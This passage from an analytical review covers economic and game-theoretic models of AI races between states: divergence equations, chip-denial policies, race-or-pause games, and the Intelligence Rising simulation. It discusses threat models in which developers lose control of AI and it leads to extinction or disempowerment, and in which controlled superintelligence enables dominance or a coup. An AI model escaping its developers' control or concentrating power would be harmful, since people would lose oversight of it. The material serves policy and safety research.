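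Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, and doubling the gap again makes it sixteenfold.

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so a shortage of workers never limits output. If investors quickly build up capital wherever it is most productive, the income gap is simply Δx + Δz. If capital adjusts slowly, income follows with a delay. The other three gaps change as follows:

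dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range (per year) | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | None |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if the follower catches up by copying, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 | Lower end: how fast research becomes obsolete. Upper end: a rough calculation |
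| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | How much developers learn from AI in use | 0 to 1 | None |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
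| μ | How much an income lead speeds up the growth of the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI investment of 0.3% to 10% of GDP |

A λ of −0.14 closes half of a gap in five years if nothing else affects it. "None" in the last column means that Sytsma found no data and deliberately chose a wide range. The same is true of AI's productivity relative to a human worker, which ranges from 1 to 16. The upper figure is for an AI that works around the clock, which is about four times the hours of a normal working week, and is up to four times as efficient as a human.

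The min and max terms represent a hardware bottleneck. Hardware "binds" when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The leader then learns only from the AI it can run, and its plans for further deployment slow down.

This test compares gaps rather than amounts, which can give odd results. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts US AI computing power at about nine times China's, a hardware gap of 2.2. If Americans used AI twice as intensively as the Chinese (an invented figure), the deployment gap would be 0.69, and the model would treat hardware as plentiful even if every American data centre were full.

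### Two ways to diverge without self-improving AI

Suppose that the head start is over (φ, ξ and ψ are zero) and that the follower can copy technology, so λx is negative. If hardware is plentiful, two equations remain:

dΔx/dt = λxΔx + βΔz

dΔz/dt = ρΔx + λzΔz

These have the same form as Richardson's, except that the reaction runs between technology and deployment instead of between two countries. His stability condition carries over, and the gaps grow without limit if

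βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of a reinforcing loop that Sytsma calls the deployment flywheel, in which wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology and so widen its use further. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. The leader can pull away if it learns faster than its technology leaks to the follower.

If hardware binds, the leader can only use the AI that its hardware supports, so Δh takes the place of Δz in the technology equation and in income. The hardware equation becomes dΔh/dt = μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh, and the condition for divergence is

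βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The second loop is hardware reinvestment. The leader spends its extra income on more chips, which let it run more AI. The experience it gains from running more AI improves its technology and raises its income again. A shortage of hardware does not necessarily help the follower, because the richer side can buy enough hardware sooner.

To illustrate the model, Sytsma published coefficients for several archetypes, each representing a different view of how AI might develop. The products in this table follow from those coefficients:

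| Archetype | βρ | λxλz | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | The gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.015 | The gap persists but does not grow |
| Flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | The gap grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 | The gap grows |

The flywheel archetype passes the first test for divergence, 0.81 against 0.04. With unlimited hardware, the flywheel would double the technology and deployment gaps every year. But the hardware gap would reach only 22% of the deployment gap, so hardware soon becomes the constraint. The archetype also passes the second test, 0.09 against 0.02. Hardware reinvestment then continues the divergence, but the gaps double only every four and a half years.

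In the stable-gap archetype, the hardware bottleneck affects whether the gap grows as well as how fast it changes. With plentiful hardware the gap would grow, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. Once hardware becomes the limit, the growth stops, because 0.01 is less than 0.015. The name "stable gap" is slightly misleading because the gap eventually closes, but it takes about 32 years to halve and the simulation covers only 20.

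### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital adjustment. Each run drew its coefficients at random from their ranges, with every value equally likely and no correlation between coefficients. The main measure of severity was whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If their incomes started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio.

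| Head start | Gap closes (fast capital) | Gap closes (slow capital) | 100-fold gap (fast capital) | 100-fold gap (slow capital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

About 79% of all runs diverge. The head start barely affects this share, because stability depends on the coefficients rather than the starting point, but it does affect how far the two blocs have moved apart by year 20. In the runs that diverge without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income in year 20 is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, even though the lead counts as decisive.

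Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that better AI sped up AI research enough to outweigh copying. Hardware reinvestment produced the gap in 80 runs, and the flywheel alone did so in two. The flywheel is rare because deployment usually outgrows hardware, as in the archetype. According to the shorter summary, the runs with self-improving AI also reached the gap sooner, after a median of about 10 years compared with 14.5 for the others.

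These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λx. Values from −0.30 to 0.50 are equally likely, so about 62.5% of runs have a positive λx. All of those runs diverge, because no other force within the published ranges is strong enough to stop it. Most of the 79% of runs that diverge therefore do so because of the range assumed for λx. Applying the hardware test alone to the published ranges leaves about 20% of runs stable, close to the simulation's 21%.

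Of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-improving AI, 78% reached a 100-fold gap, compared with between 5% and 6% of the roughly 1,500 runs without it. Almost half of the runs without it still diverged. Sytsma reports that the results hardly change with a 50-fold threshold or a smaller share of income going to capital. A narrower range for λx would change them far more.

The upper limit of that range, 0.5, is calculated from several estimates. Software progress currently doubles the effective computing power available to AI about every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research would quadruple this rate, adding 3 × 1.4 a year. Sytsma also assumes that half of this increase affects the technology gap, and that the follower can't obtain a quarter of that half. Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, rounded down to 0.5.

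But this calculation gives the speed at which the technology gap widens each year, whereas λx is the extra speed for each unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1. With a constant push of 0.5 a year and λx at −0.15, the gap would level off at 3.3, or a 28-fold lead. With λx at 0.5, any gap would grow by 65% a year without limit. The estimate seems to belong in φ, the head start, if φ were allowed to last.

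### Stopping a lead

Sytsma then took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower intervene once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Under one policy, "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and hampers its research and investment. Under the other, "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries.

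The medium version of denial cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The medium version of containment cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. Each change is half as large in the weak versions and 1.5 times as large in the strong versions.

| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-improving AI | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
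| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Neither policy does much against self-improving AI. When strong denial fails to prevent the 100-fold gap in these runs, it delays it by only 1.3 years on average, compared with 6.9 years in the other runs. This is largely because the policies are small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the positive values of λx go up to 0.5, so in most of these runs better AI still speeds up research enough to keep the gap growing. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would look much more effective, but Sytsma does not discuss what such a policy might be.

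The equations also show why containment does worse than denial. When hardware is the limiting factor, the leader already wants to deploy more AI than it can run, so ρ and λz drop out of the condition for divergence and two of containment's three changes have no effect on the income gap. In the flywheel archetype, medium containment lowers the long-run growth rate of the gaps only from 0.154 to 0.139 a year, while strong denial lowers it to 0.006. Under strong denial the gaps still grow, so the advantage remains decisive by definition, but they would take more than a century to double.

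Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-improving AI, strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap in about 25% of cases if the follower acts early, twice as often as when it waits for a fivefold gap. The evidence from runs without self-improving AI is more mixed. Strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap, tripling the policy's strength raises its success rate from 30% to 93%. These percentages also come from only about 80 runs.

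### Where rivalry enters

The model is mostly economic and has no variable for fear, military power, alliances or trade between the blocs. According to the shorter summary, it traces income gaps rather than geopolitical power. It also assumes that developers can keep AI under control, so a race cannot make AI less safe in the model. A related essay by Davidson (2025), *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, likewise sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead.

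Rivalry first enters the model through the range for μ. The bottom of the range represents business as usual and is based on worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, which was about 0.4% of world output. The top represents a wartime mobilisation in which governments treat AI as decisive for national security. US spending is already above the bottom of the range. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024, though not all of that is for AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the planned expansion of AI data centres alone would cost an average of 3.6% of US output a year from 2025 to 2032.

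Each run holds μ constant for 20 years, so a government can't respond to falling behind by mobilising more. The same μ applies to both blocs, so a higher value helps the richer one. In the stable-gap archetype, raising μ from 0.05 to above 0.064 makes the gap grow. More intense rivalry therefore favours the leader, even if the follower is just as determined.

However, a share of GDP probably cannot be converted into μ at all. In Sytsma's equation for ordinary capital, the two blocs save the same share of their income, and that share cancels out. The capital gap follows the income gap at a speed that depends only on how fast capital wears out. If hardware accumulated the same way, raising both blocs' spending from 0.3% to 10% of GDP would not change μ in the long run. The hardware gap would respond only if one bloc increased its share more than the other.

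Rivalry probably also affects λx, because it encourages secrecy. If secrecy slowed copying in the stable-gap archetype from 15% of the gap a year to less than 10%, the gap would grow there too. However, the model does not make λx depend on how hostile the blocs are.

Geopolitics also enters the model through policy, which Sytsma treats as an outside shock. Intervention costs the follower nothing, the leader never retaliates, and the strength of the policy does not depend on how alarmed anyone is. The fivefold trigger does add a rudimentary form of feedback, because a change in the gap sets off a change in the coefficients, but it works only once and in one direction.

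The simulation also reverses the direction of the real chip controls. In it, the poorer bloc restricts the richer one's access to chips, whereas the United States restricts exports to a country with far less computing power. Controls by the leader would be best represented by ψ, the leader's head start in hardware, which Sytsma says can come from control over supply chains. But ψ lasts at most 24 months before it fades, and the US controls have already lasted more than twice as long.

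### The missing response to a growing gap

In the flywheel archetype, the leader's technology, deployment and hardware each get an extra 0.5 a year of growth for six months. This gives it a lead of about 28% in each and an income 1.6 times the follower's. If the extra growth then ends, the equations with hardware as the binding constraint produce a 100-fold income gap after about 13 years and a 1.8-million-fold gap after 20, though the follower would probably respond long before the gap grew that large.

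Sytsma notes in a footnote that if the follower's efforts to catch up intensified as the gap grew, the model would produce a "very large, but finite, gap" instead of unlimited divergence. The published equations already let the follower gain more in absolute terms when it is further behind, because λx multiplies the gap. But the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year whether it is 5% or a hundredfold behind, so in this sense its effort does not intensify.

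An extra term shows how much depends on this. Suppose that in the flywheel archetype, the fraction of the technology gap that closes each year is 0.2 + cΔx instead of a constant 0.2. The coefficient c, which is invented, measures how strongly the follower's effort responds to being behind. Setting all the changes to zero gives a technology gap of 0.7/c and an equal hardware gap:

| c | Catch-up rate when the leader's technology is twice as good | Long-run income gap |
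|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.2 million-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 106-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 16-fold |
| 1 | 0.89 | 4-fold |

The gap is always finite, but whether it is "very large" depends on c. Near parity the extra term is close to zero, so a small lead still grows, and every row would still count as a decisive economic advantage under a stability test. Because the same label applies to a fourfold gap and a millionfold one, it is of little use to a government deciding how concerned to be.

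Rivalry also feeds back into AI development through a balancing loop, in which a widening gap alarms the follower and prompts it to make more effort, which narrows the gap. The loop could also run through investment. If the follower spent a larger share of its income on hardware as it fell behind, it would offset part of μ. The flywheel archetype stops diverging once the net value of μ drops from 0.1 to below 0.036. If the leader responded by increasing its own spending, μ would rise again.

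Alarm can achieve only so much, because the follower also has less to spend. Sytsma calculates that if the leader is 100 times richer and invests 10% of its income in hardware, it spends as much on hardware in one year as the follower's whole economy produces in ten. The follower could not match that, however determined it was. Copying is cheaper than building, so a response through technology could remain effective for longer than one through hardware.

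The evidence on how catch-up depends on the size of the gap comes from companies rather than states. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied 12 AI developers on LM Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. Trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category, such as coding or mathematics, was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in that category in the developer's next models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%.

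That is strong evidence of catching up, but mostly of the kind already in Sytsma's equations, in which a laggard closes a fixed fraction of the gap. Gan's diffusion term works the same way. Raman and colleagues found the strongest catch-up among weaker models, which might mean that catch-up intensifies as the gap widens, but improvement was tied more to a developer's own weakness in a category than to an unusually strong rival. Easier gains may therefore explain the pattern better than competitive pressure does. A ranking based on users' votes also provides little evidence about hardware or income, where the most durable leads in the RAND model arise.

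### Competition as a fixed multiplier

Burtsev's model of self-improving AI includes competition between states more explicitly, as one of three scenarios. The first two are closed laboratories that share little with each other and an open ecosystem that shares a lot. In the third, "global competition", rival blocs put more resources into research but take longer to absorb each other's advances. Burtsev represents the extra resources by multiplying research effort by 1.2, and the slower exchange by a one-year delay before an improvement in AI makes further research more productive.

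| Scenario | Effort multiplier | Delay (years) | Years until artificial general intelligence | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The global competition scenario reaches artificial general intelligence first, but the open ecosystem reaches superintelligence first, with a third less effort. Burtsev chose all of these values for illustration. Effort, delay and sharing change together between scenarios, so the table cannot show how much of the difference is due to competition. The multiplier's own effect is clearest in the baseline, where AI does not help with research. There it cuts the time to artificial general intelligence from 24 years to 20, and the wait for superintelligence by the same proportion.

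The multiplier speeds up progress but does not affect whether improvements build on each other, because it scales the gains from better AI and the growing difficulty of research equally. It stays at 1.2 whether a bloc is ahead or behind, and whatever its rival achieves. Like Sytsma's μ, it represents rivalry as a condition that the modeller sets at the start.

If each bloc's effort responded to its rival's progress, competition could also affect whether improvements die away or build on each other. Suppose, using invented figures, that each unit of progress by one of two identical blocs leads to 0.8 units of later progress for itself and 0.1 for its rival. The total of 0.9 is below one, so improvements die away. If each bloc also works harder as its rival advances, enough to add another 0.2, the total rises to 1.1 and improvements build on each other.

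As in Richardson's equations, a response to the gap between the blocs does not cause runaway growth, because the leader relaxes as the follower works harder. The rival's progress adds 0.2 and the bloc's own progress subtracts 0.2, so the total stays at 0.9. A modeller who adds the return arrow therefore has to decide whether governments respond to a rival's strength or to its lead, and whether a government that is ahead would really slow down.

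## Models in which states choose whether to race

Sytsma and Burtsev fix the intensity of rivalry before their models start, whereas game-theoretic models derive it from what each government wants and what it expects the other to do. A game lists the players, their options and a payoff for every combination of choices. A state's best reply is the option with the highest payoff, given what the other state does. Each state's best reply depends on the other's choice, so the influence runs both ways. The modeller resolves this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither state would change alone. Unlike Richardson's arms-race equations, which leave out deliberation, these games mainly represent how states deliberate.

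### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to formalise a race for powerful AI in this way. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

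Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

s = µ ÷ (en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en

With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, neither has any reason to cut safety.

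### When self-interest favours a pause

In this model, teams with maximum enmity consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allowed a disaster to be far worse than any defeat and asked when a state would want a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing makes a state less likely to win, but its AI is safe if it does.

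A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. Loss of control costs both states C, whoever caused it. State i's expected payoff is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

where s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The chances of winning depend on the gap in capability and on σ, a measure of uncertainty. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause

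- if its rival also pauses, when C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1;
- even if its rival races, when C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The payoffs to one state are:

| C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
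| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

At C = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer a mutual pause. Above C = 1.59 it becomes a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above C = 8.86 each state pauses whatever the other does. Because a safe defeat is worth 0 here, C = 1.59 means that a catastrophe is 1.59 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A government that fears human extinction could easily consider catastrophe that bad.

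The upper threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, while its chance of a safe win falls from 43% to 18%.

A gap between the states changes the picture:

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both pause, or both race | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.59 | 1.59–8.86 | – | above 8.86 |
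| 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79–4.31 | – | above 4.31 |
| 88% | below 1.35 | – | 1.35–3.56 | above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates when the states are close to parity, but their formulas only partly support this. At parity, a race remains possible up to a cost of 8.86. But the range of costs over which a race is the only equilibrium is widest, extending up to about 3.1, when the frontrunner has a 79% chance of winning. The laggard then still has a good enough chance of winning to race, and the frontrunner is not far enough ahead to ignore the laggard.

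A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. For equal states, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to 0.81 and 5.9. Doubling σ reduces them to 0.76 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much the outcome depends on luck.

This also means that somebody builds a superintelligence even if both states pause, so the model's "moratorium" is a slower and perfectly safe race. Suppose instead that a pausing state cannot win, and that a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state. A mutual pause then becomes an equilibrium at C = 2.33 instead of 1.59. But no value of C, however large, would make a state better off pausing while its rival races, because the rival would win for certain and the risk would still be 15%. The model therefore no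 longer supports pausing regardless of what the rival does, although a state racing alone might take more care, which would weaken this result.

### Fear of AI as a balancing loop

C reflects how much harm governments believe a loss of control would do, since they act on that belief. If more capable AI frightens them, C rises and they pause, which slows progress and creates a balancing loop. Fear of a *rival* with AI speeds progress up instead.

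Suppose C starts at 1 and rises by 1 each year of racing (an invented rate). Two equal states that trusted each other could pause after one year, when C reached 2. Without any trust, they would race for eight years, until C reached 9, and one of them might well have built a superintelligence by then.

AI progress may also convince governments that the winner will take everything. If W rose from 0.5 to 1, the lower threshold would rise from 0.29 to 1.59. The loop would slow the race only if fear of losing control grew faster than the threshold.

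Roussel and colleagues treat C as exogenous in the equations and argue separately that it is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. They also cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the network of government safety institutes that followed. These examples show growing concern among researchers and the public, but they are weaker evidence about the governments that would have to pause. One of them is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The US Treasury Secretary has said that America can't pause because China won't. This suggests either a low C or little trust, which call for different remedies.

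### If nobody pauses

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens, starts from the assumption that no international agreement stops dangerous AI. It concentrates on scenarios in which AI automates the main bottlenecks of AI research. A single factor, how good a country's best AI is at improving AI, then drives every strategically important capability. The best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow, until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Superpowers that expect this will race, with heavy state support, towards one of three outcomes:

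- the winner gains permanent dominance;
- the developers lose control of their AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment;
- a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.

The attack follows from the assumption about research. If the gap only widens, a laggard's prospects get worse every year, and at some point it has one last chance to act. If it gives a strike a 30% chance of stopping the leader without a ruinous war, it will strike once it thinks its chance of keeping its independence by waiting has fallen below 30%. But it has to see that moment coming, so the model predicts an attack only if AI progress is easy to forecast or the leader fails to hide its programme.

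Smaller countries can do little in this model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding chips or chipmaking equipment, but only for the few years it would need to build its own supply chain. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten retaliation, but nobody could say exactly which step in AI research should trigger it. The paper calls the remaining option the "Vassal's Wager". A country allies itself with one superpower and hopes that its patron wins, avoids war, keeps control of its AI and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

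The weakest assumption is that a lead can only grow. In Sytsma's model, whether it grows depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than copying closes the gap. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that no fixed threshold brings supremacy. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would be unlikely to lose its independence. Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to supremacy. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a decisive advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, which is technically very demanding. But rivals might fear such an advantage even if nobody knew whether it was possible, and that fear is enough to motivate a race or a strike. If progress levels off before AI automates research, Amadori and his co-authors expect no single factor to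 decide the outcome and offer no detailed forecast.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that under these assumptions, states should not race.

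A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack. The racing state could escape this danger if its rival was unaware of the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but that is hard with a project of that size. The rival might also hold off if the race was so close that it still expected to win, but such a close race would leave no time for safety. Espionage by the rival adds to the problem, because it lets the rival keep up if it works and gives the rival more reason to attack if it fails.

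An AI able to defeat any army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. A sudden military advantage implies very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways to control the AI. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup easier. An American victory could therefore end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

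Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the second number in each cell belongs to the row player.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine.

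In another example, the decision to race depends on beliefs about the rival. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers that outcome equally disastrous. If the US government cares only about survival, it builds the superintelligence. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10%.

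The two papers describe similar dangers but make different forecasts because they focus on different equilibria of the same kind of game. Amadori and his co-authors rule out an agreement at the start, so only the racing equilibrium remains. Katzke and Futerman weigh the dangers against the benefits of racing, which makes mutual restraint an equilibrium too. Neither paper establishes which equilibrium states would reach.

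### What states can see, believe and promise

More information about a rival is not always safer. For two teams with µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and so does a leader that can see a close competitor. Amadori and co-authors add that a visible lead may provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument, by contrast, requires states to observe each other, because a state will hold back only if it can check that its rival does too.

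These claims concern different kinds of information, since an agreement requires evidence of what a rival is doing, while the dangers come from knowing how capable it is. In practice, inspectors may struggle to collect one without the other. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far fewer chips. A more immediate difficulty is that large data centres also serve ordinary customers. The satellite images of Horinger showed how many chips the site could power, but not what the chips were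 computing.

The lower C is, the more reliable the checks have to be. In the example with equal states, when C is 2, pausing is the better choice if a state is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause too. That threshold falls to 31% when C is 4 and to 3% when C is 8. Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect therefore holds for governments that are already very frightened of AI, but a moderately worried government would need good checks.

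Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. That would make both a pause and a preventive war less likely, since a nuclear-armed state would hardly attack another to stop research that looked harmless. A visible "intelligence explosion" could quickly change this view. Rendall and colleagues compare such an event to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war.

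A government can also believe that winning the race would bring dominance without believing that the AI would be dangerous. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) found that experts who expect the first superintelligence to bring dominance also tend to assume that its operators can control it. Experts who expect extinction largely agree with them about the speed and power of AI but reject that assumption. Katzke and Futerman argue persuasively that a decisive weapon would be disastrous if it escaped, but they take no position on how likely that is.

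Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C. If instead one of two equal states has a C of 10 and the other a C of 1, the worried state pauses and the other races. Persuading only one government of the danger therefore mainly gives the other the lead. The state that races wins 82% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is still 12%.

States also have to keep their promises. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so Katzke and Futerman see little need for enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma at C = 1, both sides would break it. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from a research institute that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, assumes distrust. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training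 and ban dangerous research. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a sequel to the 2025 geopolitical model, smaller countries would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the superpowers. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might itself help monitor agreements or make commitments binding, but it could do so only after it had been built.

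### Putting time back

An equilibrium doesn't show how states reach it or how long they take. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the best reply to a fully safe rival is a safety level of 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, followed by 0.62, 0.57 and 0.54, and the series approaches 0.5. The equilibrium is the same whether each reply takes a year or a week, but only the slower pace would leave time to negotiate before safety fell close to 0.5.

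Where there are two equilibria, the outcome depends on whether the states are already racing. Equal states that are racing, with no trust between them, continue until C reaches 8.86. Once both have paused, neither has a reason to resume until C falls to 1.59. The same level of fear can therefore sustain either a race or a pause, and a crisis that frightened both governments only briefly could have a lasting effect.

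Dynamic games let players move more than once as conditions change. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) simulates many countries whose investment depends on their relative market positions, and tracks which come to dominate. Roussel and colleagues suggest a dynamic version of their own game, in which they expect a state would pause until it had more to gain from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work.

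In a repeated game, the fear of losing future cooperation can hold an agreement together even in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs at C = 1 are yearly amounts, a state that secretly breaks a pause gets 0.57 a year instead of 0.50 until its rival notices, and 0.28 a year once both are racing. If the rival takes k years to notice, and the state values each year at a fraction d of the year before, the state keeps the agreement when d^k is at least 0.241. With d = 0.7, the agreement survives if breaches are discovered within three years, but not if discovery takes four.

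This calculation assumes that there is always another year in which to punish a breach. A race to superintelligence may end as soon as one state succeeds, and a state that expected to succeed before its rival noticed the breach would have no future cooperation to lose. Repetition can therefore support limits on each new generation of AI while superintelligence is still distant, but it offers much less protection when superintelligence is close and breaking the agreement is most dangerous.

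## What experts say about the loop

Game-theoretic models show what governments would do if they calculated their interests correctly. Researchers have also asked people who know about AI or international relations for their views, and put them in a government's position to watch what they do. Few of these researchers set out to study how AI and rivalry affect each other.

### A race with human players

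Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe what the game's organisers learned from 43 sessions, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent.

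A turn covers two years. Each team decides how to use its AI research capacity and can take two policy actions of any kind. The teams choose at the same time and can keep some of their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, and the results become the starting point for the next turn. In effect, this is time-slicing with people instead of probability tables. AI progress in one turn can frighten a government in the next, and nobody has to estimate the strength of that link in advance.

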